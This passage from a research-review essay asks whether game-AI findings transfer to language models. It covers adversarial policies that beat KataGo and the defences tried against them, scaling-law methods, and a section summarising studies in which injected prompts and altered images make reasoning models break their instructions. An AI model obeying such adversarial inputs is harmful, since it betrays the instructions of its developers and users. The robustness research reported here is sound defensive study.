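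The conclusion is plausible but claims more than the experiment shows. Reinforcement learning lasted only 150 steps, a single pass through the positions, and performance might have risen past the plateau in a longer run. Hwang and colleagues cite another project that trained a language model on 20 billion tokens of complete chess games and reached a rating of 1,788. This supports their view that the shortfall came from a lack of chess knowledge, which a language model can learn.

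These results are compatible with SPIRAL because Hwang and colleagues tested their models only on chess. Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker have so few rules and positions that a small language model can follow the games well enough to learn from their outcomes. In chess, the same kind of training has to teach the model to keep track of the board before it can reward a good plan.

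## Whether more search corrects a strong player's errors

The small language models in the chess experiment couldn't keep track of the board. KataGo never has that problem, and it plays far better than any person. But researchers have found positions that it misjudges and many beginners would judge correctly. If search could make up for a bad value estimate, KataGo should handle these positions easily, since it can run thousands or even millions of simulations before each move.

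### Training an opponent for KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first posted in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues searched for such positions by training a program to beat KataGo. This program, the adversary, played against a frozen copy of that year's strongest well-tested KataGo network. The adversary started from random weights and trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the network's weights.

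The adversary's tree search assumed that KataGo would play a move drawn from KataGo's policy network, whereas an ordinary search would look for the opponent's best reply, so the adversary could plan around KataGo's likely mistakes. The adversary first played weak, early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally the frozen network with up to 131,072 simulations per move.

The first adversary trained against KataGo took 20 GPU-days, or 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute, and the second took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14 per cent. Neither plays Go well. A novice on the research team beat both, and the second ranked at about beginner level on a public server. These results break the transitivity that Elo ratings depend on, because an adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

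### Passing too early

The first adversary exploited Tromp–Taylor scoring, which also caused a bug in Jang's code. It secured one corner and left a few dead stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Tromp–Taylor rules don't remove dead stones, so KataGo got no points for the empty area around them. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

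KataGo had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others, and the researchers had switched off its options for human-style play, so its losses are hard to dismiss as a technicality. In a sample of 250 games without search, it passed and lost 247 times, each time after estimating its chance of winning at over 99.5 per cent.

A little search fixes the problem. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, about 15 per cent when KataGo used 8 simulations per move, and none when it used 32 or more. This is probably because two passes end the game, so the search needs to look only two moves ahead to get the true result from the rules.

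The researchers also forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The first adversary then lost every game. However, the ban made KataGo blunder in positions where any move loses stones and passing is correct.

### Groups that form a ring

The second adversary trained against KataGo with this ban in place and found a different weakness. It builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with simple moves, such as capturing some of the adversary's stones next to it, but its evaluation often doesn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture. This is a misjudgement under any scoring rule, because the captured stones leave the board.

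The ring itself seems to cause the network's errors. In one position, changing the colour of one stone broke the ring without changing who was winning or which groups were safe, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Wu has suggested that the network uses a local procedure to evaluate whether a group is safe, and that this procedure fails on larger groups.

The table shows how the second adversary did against KataGo without the ban on passing.

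| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The difference between the last two rows could be chance, since each covers only 50 games. Wang and colleagues estimate that 512 simulations add about 1,760 Elo points to KataGo's bare network against ordinary opponents, raising it from the level of a weak professional to well above the best human. With eight times as many simulations, KataGo still won fewer than 3% of its games against the adversary.

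People can use the ring strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since beaten several Go programs in the same way. A weak player might still fail with the strategy, because the attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

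### Why averaging keeps the error

As in any AlphaZero-style search, KataGo's value for a move is an average of the network's estimates, and only finished games add true results to it. Suppose that each estimate is off by a shared bias b plus an independent random error of typical size σ. The average of n estimates is then off by about

b ± σ/√n

More simulations shrink the random part but leave the bias unchanged.

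For example, suppose KataGo can either save its ring, which wins, or take a few points elsewhere, which loses. The network evaluates the ring as safe even if KataGo doesn't save it, so it gives a value of 0.90 to saving the ring and 0.95 to taking the points. If KataGo takes the points, the opponent attacks the ring, KataGo replies, and the opponent captures the ring and ends the game. The result is 0 for KataGo, but the network gives 0.95 to every position before the capture.

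| Simulations after taking the points | Average value |
|---|---|
| 100 that stop before the end | 0.950 |
| The same 100, and 1 that reaches the end | 0.941 |
| The same 100, and 5 that reach the end | 0.905 |
| The same 100, and 6 that reach the end | 0.896 |

Saving the ring looks better only after six simulations have reached the end. If 10,000 simulations had stopped early instead of 100, 556 would have to reach the end. The correction is fairly quick once it starts, because the search then rates the winning line as the opponent's best choice and sends most further simulations down it. But a program that plays its most-visited move also needs enough simulations for the safe move to overtake the other in visits.

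Reaching the end is harder. With three plausible moves per turn, there are 27 lines of three moves but 6,561 lines of eight. The network rates the ring as safe, so the search is unlikely to try the attack. In a real game, the search can stop short of the final score, because the network usually rates its position as losing once the ring is captured or about to be. The capture therefore corresponds to the end of the game in the example.

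The adversary learned to make the capture come longer after KataGo's last chance to win. The average gap was 6.4 moves in 25 games that KataGo lost with 1,600 simulations per move, and 8.4 moves in 25 games that it lost with 10 million.

Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 simulations and searched them again for longer. KataGo found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 simulations, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. In five other positions, from games it had lost with a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move every time with a billion simulations. All these positions come from lost games, so they are hard cases, but they show that correcting an error can take far more search than is practical.

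### Three attempted repairs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. Each row of the table gives results for a different adversary at high search budgets.

| Program | Adversary's training compute as a share of the program's | Adversary's wins at 4,096 simulations | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
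| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 10% | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 467% | – | 78% |

(The first row has 10 per cent instead of 14 because this paper puts KataGo's own training compute higher. The adversary in the third row also played the December 2023 network and won 35 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations, more than the 27 per cent shown.)

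Wu introduced the first defence in December 2022, when he began playing 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. That share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original adversary, but further training produced adversaries that beat it again. In February 2024 Wu added positions from one of these, and that adversary's win rate at 4,096 simulations fell from 65 to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the new KataGo network, and it won 75 per cent of its games against that network. Human players find the successive attacks so similar that anyone who can defend against one can defend against them all.

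They also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and can't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. The adversary that exploits this won 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

The second defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In every round KataGo quickly learned to win over 95 per cent of games against the latest adversary, but the final adversary still beat the final version of KataGo. Two more adversaries, trained without access to the intermediate networks, won 81 and 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations. They won only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096, so the defence gave some protection. The defence also made KataGo weaker in general, since the undefended network beat the defended one in 66 per cent of games with equal search.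 Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, which limited the number of rounds.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer instead of convolutional layers, to test whether those layers caused the weakness. The program reached top human level with 32,768 simulations but had the same weakness. The adversary in the last row used more compute in total than the program it beat, but most of that went to training the original adversary, and adapting the original took less compute than training the transformer.

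The researchers now suspect that self-play causes the player's errors, because both sides share the same blind spot and so never exploit it. They haven't tested this. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents as one remedy.

It is unclear whether anyone has fixed KataGo's exploitability since these tests. The newest network tested is from May 2024, the month the KataGo project began releasing larger ones. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists this weakness among the imperfections of AlphaZero-style training, but it cites earlier attacks and doesn't test a newer network.

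### Reasoning models under attack

Language models have a similar problem with inputs designed to make them break their instructions. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more reasoning helps by giving OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more test-time compute without training them against the attacks.

More reasoning helped most when the correct behaviour was unambiguous, such as solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked section of the prompt. In many of these tasks, the attackers' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased, though in some it rose at first. More reasoning helped less reliably with requests that might or might not break a safety policy. Human graders often disagreed about those requests, and more reasoning can't settle a question that the policy leaves open. A model can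 check its answer against a clear rule, much as a search can use the true result when it reaches the end of a game.

Attacks using images were also harder to defend against. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered pictures succeeded 46 per cent of the time against a version of o1 that reads images, and still 39 per cent with the most reasoning tested. The paper proposes that extra reasoning protects a model only if its training has already made it fairly robust to that kind of input. One experiment measured how unlikely a model was to write the text an attacker wanted, before and after adding an instruction to ignore text in the image. The measure rose from 12.4 to 21.1 for the most robust of three models, but only from 7.0 to 7.2 for the second. The attack on the least robust model succeeded despite the instruction.

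They also retrained the part of an open reasoning model that processes images. Extra reasoning added much more robustness after this retraining than the little it had added before. In one example, the original model wrote that a weevil's characteristic snout was absent and then answered incorrectly, while the retrained model kept mentioning the snout.

Reasoning that starts from a misread picture is the closest parallel to KataGo's errors with rings of stones, because it tends to keep the mistake, as search does with a wrong value estimate. In Go, too, search seems to help more after training on the weakness. Without a defence, KataGo lost 97 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations, while after nine rounds of training it lost 4 or 5 per cent to the two new adversaries. But it still lost 59 per cent to the strongest adversary, so this pattern doesn't hold against every opponent.

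More reasoning can also make a model less secure. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also became more robust when they reasoned for longer, if attackers had no access to the reasoning. When attackers had access, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effects may differ in newer ones.

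## How researchers judge whether a small result transfers

The resemblance between KataGo's trouble with rings of stones and a reasoning model's trouble with altered pictures is weak evidence of transfer, because the two systems differ so much in size. Jones's largest Hex runs used about 10¹⁷ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or five billion times as many. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a five-billionfold increase takes about 14 years.

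Newer models may have used more training compute than Grok 4, but developers often disclose too little to tell. For some language models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, so using those estimates to test whether compute predicts scores would be circular.

The gap comes from the experiments' small compute budgets rather than their use of games. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says AlphaGo Zero's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, far more than any other AI system of its time and only about 1,700 times less than Grok 4's.

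AI companies face a milder version of the same problem. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news publication Transformer, quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who says that a company has to get its algorithms right in experiments before it pays for a large run. Most of the methods below come from this kind of work, where the small and large systems are both language models. Transfer is harder to judge for a game experiment because its small system differs from a large language model in kind as well as size.

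### Predicting cases left out of the fit

The most direct test is to fit a formula to small cases and compare its predictions with larger cases left out of the fit. Jones did this with Hex, where going from 6×6 to 9×9 boards means extrapolating across a 350-fold increase in compute. Khatri and colleagues forecast reinforcement learning results across a two- to threefold increase.

Prediction errors grow as a result is extrapolated to more compute. If a power law's exponent is wrong by 0.05, the prediction is off by about a third at 350 times the original compute and by a factor of three at five billion times.

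A held-out case also tests only the variable that changed, which in Hex was the size of the board.

### Repeating a result in other games and networks

Jones wanted to know whether his smooth curves would appear in other games. Neumann and Gros found power laws in Connect Four and Pentago, but the slopes were less than half as steep as in Hex. Jang writes that preliminary experiments with AutoGo suggest Go networks improve predictably with both training and test-time compute. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he also proposed repeating the board-size experiment in Go, which people can play on a board of any size.

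Researchers can rule out an explanation by changing the network instead of the game. Tseng and colleagues' Go program used a vision transformer and had the same weakness with rings of stones as KataGo, so convolutional layers can't be the whole cause.

Similarly, in language research, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that when modeling speech, transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found the same with text in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

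Repeating a result gives stronger evidence when the cases have little in common. Hex, Connect Four and Pentago all have exact rules and a clear winner, and the studies used AlphaZero for all three. Agreement among them therefore supports a claim about language less strongly than agreement among results from three unrelated fields would.

### A ladder of sizes

Training the same design at many sizes shows whether a trend changes between the smallest and the largest. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of text. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models. They set the learning rate and batch size by rules based on model size, so that a model wouldn't perform poorly merely because its settings suited another size.

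To predict the largest models from the smaller ones, they fitted two curves in sequence. One gives the loss L from the training compute C, and the other gives test accuracy from the loss:

L = A / C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

All the letters except C and L are constants that the fit has to find.

Results from a series of model sizes can mislead if every size shares the same flaw. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used scaling laws to recommend spending extra compute mainly on larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow equally, which became known as the Chinchilla rule, after their model. Later studies traced the error to the small sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used, to parameters they had left out of the count, and to a warm-up period that was the same length for every size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate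 that the two rules are about equally efficient in the range Kaplan and colleagues tested, but that at the training budgets of 2023, the older rule would have required 3.7 times as much compute.

Nobody has a series of experiments that leads step by step from models that play Hex to models of English, because the same quantity would have to increase at every step while everything else stayed fixed. A researcher could use a language model trained on game records as an intermediate step, but that would change the kind of training data as well as the amount.

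### Whether small runs rank choices correctly

Someone choosing between two training methods only needs to predict which will score higher, not their exact scores. But even a small prediction error can reverse that order. If two methods will score 40 and 41 per cent, forecasts of 41 and 40 are each off by one point but rank the wrong method first.

Magnusson and colleagues trained small and large models on 25 collections of text and compared the collections in pairs. They measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs in which the collection that produced the better small model also produced the better large one. With small models of 150 million parameters and large models of 1 billion, decision accuracy was about 80 per cent, or 240 of the 300 pairs. Guessing would get 150 right. Each small model took about 2 per cent as much compute as a large one.

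None of the eight methods tried for fitting curves to the ladder of model sizes gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking at one size. This is surprising because fitted curves can in principle predict that one collection will overtake another as models grow, while a ranking at one size can't. But the curves are also sensitive to noise, and two runs that differ only in their random seed can easily end up a couple of percentage points apart.

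How well small models predict the ranking of large models depends on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models give a useful ranking with about 100,000 times less compute than the large models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a useful ranking requires nearly complete runs of the large models. On two programming tests, decision accuracy rose from near chance to 80 per cent when the small models were compared by the probability they gave to correct answers instead of by how many they got right. On two mathematics tests, it stayed near chance unless the large models were also compared by probability. This is a problem for research on reasoning, because much of the evidence comes from mathematics.

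The check took 820,000 GPU-hours on H100s, over 1,600 times as many as Jones used for training. But the largest runs used 7 × 10²⁰ operations, and Grok 4 used about 700,000 times as many.

The same method could test Jang's claim that techniques which speed up Go training will probably work for language models too. A researcher would rank about 20 techniques by how much they help in Go and compare that with their ranking in a language model. Jang doesn't report such a comparison. Transformers seem to rank differently in the two domains, since they are standard in language models but haven't beaten convolutional networks in his Go experiments. However, one such difference is far too little evidence to judge the claim.

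### Gains that depend on scale

A new method could outperform an old one at both small and large scale even if the size of its benefit changes a lot between them. Gundlach and colleagues measure that benefit with the compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach a certain loss, the new one needs C/f(C) to reach the same loss.

In a comparison of LSTMs with modern transformers, the gain was 7.9 at a loss of 3.4 and 29 at a loss of 2.5, after subtracting 1.9, the estimated loss that no model could remove. At 2017 training budgets, the gain is about 77.

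The gain grows because the two networks improve at different rates. If the remaining loss falls as C^(−a) for the LSTM and as C^(−b) for the transformer, then

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

which is constant only if a equals b. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues give for transformers, the two measured gains imply that f roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. A researcher who made the comparison only at the smallest scale would have seen a useful improvement, but not one that deserved to replace everything else.

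Most other changes to transformers since 2017 gave less than a twofold gain, and together they hardly affected the exponent. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for moving from LSTMs to transformers, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. This supports Jang's suspicion that the benefits of KataGo's methods don't fully add up.

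The finding contradicts *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues fitted formulas to the results of published models and concluded that changes in the exponents had contributed very little. They estimated a 22,000-fold total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain, and on a logarithmic scale 88 per cent of that comes from the move to transformers and the switch to Chinchilla's rule, two changes whose benefit depends on scale.

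That reconstruction relies on a long extrapolation. The researchers' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and they extended the curves to 2023 compute budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning, which few people have attempted.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales, and contrasts two formulas for capability C, with algorithm quality A and training compute T:

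C = A · T

C = min(A, T) · T

With T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability under either formula. Raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten under the first formula but has no effect under the second unless T also increases. The paper suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they needed them as budgets grew. If so, there could be equally good methods for small budgets that nobody has looked for.

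Small experiments can also lead researchers to discard a good idea. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method might reduce performance at small scale but improve it at large scale. A game researcher with one graphics card would drop such a method and see no reason in the results to try it again with more compute.

### Reproducing a large model's fault

Researchers can also start with a problem seen in a large model and try to reproduce it in a small one. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* with two faults that had ruined large training runs.

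One fault occurs when a transformer's attention scores grow too large. The network computes a score for each pair of positions and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 1 and 2 give weights of 0.27 and 0.73, but scores of 100 and 200 give almost exactly 0 and 1. In a vision model with 22 billion parameters, the scores grew so large that each position took information from only one other, and training failed.

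Wortsman and colleagues made attention scores grow in the same way in small transformers by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Normalising the numbers that go into the scores, the remedy used in the large model, also worked in the small ones. With it, they could train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3.

In the other fault, the scores for the next token drift towards very large negative numbers. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced it in a model with only 2.4 million parameters, and again the known remedy worked. It adds a small penalty to the loss,

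0.0001 · (log Z)²

where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the scores.

A remedy that works at both sizes is much better evidence than matching symptoms. Training can fail for many reasons, but if one specific change prevents the failure in both models, the cause is probably the same. This isn't certain, because different remedies can prevent the same failure. In the larger models tested, weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's weights during training, also prevented the second fault.

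An intervention can also have opposite effects at different model sizes. When Wortsman and colleagues changed how the attention scores are scaled, the loss fell slightly in their smallest model and rose in their largest.

Researchers can make a similar comparison between games and language by intervening on a network's activations, as with activation patching in Leela. They have steered a Sokoban network's plans and Qwen-3's rhymes in much the same way, but they have not shown that the two networks plan by the same mechanism.

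This approach works best for faults that someone has already seen in a large model. Wortsman and colleagues left out one important fault, sudden spikes in the loss. But they found one new problem by following a trend. As models grew, the gradients shrank towards 10⁻⁸, a constant in the training algorithm that is normally too small to matter, so the updates became too weak. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved a model with 4.8 billion parameters.

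Later work by Gundlach and colleagues gives another reason to test for faults separately. They note that some changes, including a newer kind of normalisation, save little compute but make training considerably more reliable. An experiment that measures only efficiency would undervalue these changes.

### Forecasts made before the run

Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a training failure. They recorded the largest attention score in each model after 2,000 training steps and fitted a curve relating that score to model size. Every run with a score above 10,000 had failed. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve predicted a score above 10,000 for the next model size, so they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters at that rate. It failed, and its largest score was close to the prediction.

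Because the forecast was made before the results for the larger cases were known, it is stronger evidence than a held-out test. A researcher who already has those results can adjust the formula to fit them, even unintentionally. But this was only one forecast, and it was about whether training would fail, not what the finished model could do.

Capabilities are much harder to forecast than loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi discusses a chart OpenAI published of its models' pretraining loss. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, so most of the progress between them must have come from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Correctly predicting GPT-5.2's loss would therefore have revealed little about its abilities. Zvi also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which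 capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Hindsight

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says that Jones's paper basically anticipated inference scaling, the use of more computation per answer. Jones published the trade-off between training and search in 2021, three years before o1. But people remember the paper because a similar trade-off later appeared in language models, which makes game experiments look more predictive than they may be.

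Suppose researchers publish 20 findings about games, and each has a 10 per cent chance of matching a later result in language models by coincidence. The chance of at least one match is

1 − 0.9²⁰

or 88 per cent. If someone had picked out one finding in advance, the chance of a coincidental match would have been only 10 per cent.

The exchange is a side result in Jones's paper. His main result was the formula for board sizes, which still has no counterpart in language. He says the experiment on the exchange was suggested by Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling in language models. The idea didn't come only from games, so the later match is a little less surprising. Jones explained why replacing training with search might take so little compute, but he didn't predict that this would happen in language models.

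A fair count of which game ideas transfer has to include those that transferred less well. PUCT breaks down when every sentence is new. DeepSeek couldn't reproduce AlphaZero's training loop with a language model. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without human games, but reasoning models build on huge amounts of human text.

The score also depends on how broadly one describes each idea. The same Go programs gave us both "more computation per move helps", which has done very well in language models, and "use Monte Carlo tree search", which has a mixed record. Some verdicts are also provisional. In 2022, language models would have provided little support for the exchange itself, and Jang thinks forward search might make a comeback.

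Recognising an important result at the time is harder still. Patel points out that in 2015 no automatic procedure could have distinguished the paper that would matter for scaling laws from one with just another plot. If researchers listed game findings before anyone knew which ones hold in language models, they could at least count fairly how many do.

### Go as independent evidence

In AutoGo's documentation, Jang argues that Go is useful for testing training techniques because it differs from language and so gives a "de-correlated signal from LLM applications". If a technique helps in both Go and language models, its success is less likely to come from a peculiarity of text data or of a popular benchmark. He adds that Go networks, like language models, learn mainly by reducing prediction error, and that Go data takes few resources to generate.

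If results in Go and language were completely uncorrelated, a success in Go would be no evidence about language. Jang's argument therefore works only if the two fields share the causes that make techniques succeed but differ in the accidents that make bad ones look good. Comparing how techniques rank in the two fields would test this directly. Jang may well be right, but he has a commercial interest, since the same page invites enquiries from buyers of training environments for game-playing research.

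He makes a separate argument about skills on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He says DeepMind's researchers learned from games and then applied that experience to language models. He sees no reason why automated AI researchers couldn't do the same, practising on problems like Go, where experiments are short and results are easy to check, before moving on to something like drug discovery. He calls this argument non-rigorous.

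Patel replied that a background in games might also be a hindrance. For some time, people blamed Google's slow progress with language models on its attachment to older approaches. Jang conceded that the question is open, but suggested that Google may have used the apparent delay well by developing its own chips. One company's history can't settle the question, because nobody knows how DeepMind would have done without the games. The skills researchers gain from games could also carry over even if none of their findings do, so evidence that one transfers doesn't show that the other does.

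### Testing one claim with all the methods

The claim that search and training can substitute for each other has more support than most claims from game experiments. The table shows how far researchers have applied each method to that claim.

| Method | Done? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting held-out cases | No | Jones measured the exchange only on 9×9 boards |
| Repeating the result | Partly | Hex and several language-model studies show an exchange, but at rates from 3× to 40× |
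| Ladder of sizes | Partly | Jones used networks of many sizes; language-model studies mostly compare existing models that differ in other ways too |
| Ranking choices | No | No study described here ranks the same training and search methods in a game and in a language model |
| Change with scale | Partly | In Hex, the rate falls from 40× for weak players to 5× for strong ones; language models lack a comparable series |
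| Reproducing a fault | No | Longer reasoning sometimes lowers a language model's accuracy, but larger trees did not weaken Jones's networks |
| Same intervention | Partly | Researchers have varied test-time compute with fixed weights in both, but varied training cleanly only in Hex |
| Forecast before the run | No | Jones gave no forecast for language models |

Two of the gaps, the lack of a held-out test and the lack of a forecast made before the run, could be filled with little compute. Jones published his code, networks and data, and his original evaluation matches took only about 100 GPU-hours. Someone could measure the trade-off between training and test-time compute on boards from 5×5 to 7×7, publish a forecast for 8×8, and then run the 8×8 matches. This would still test the result only within Hex.

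For language models, the equivalent is a family of models that differ only in size and amount of training, each tested with several token budgets. Khatri and colleagues used 400,000 GPU-hours, which gives some idea of how much compute this would take. A forecast taken from Hex would also have to be specific enough to be proved wrong. "Between 5 and 40 times" covers so many outcomes that confirming it would mean little. A riskier forecast is that the rate will fall as models approach the highest possible score on a test, as it did in Hex when players approached perfect play.
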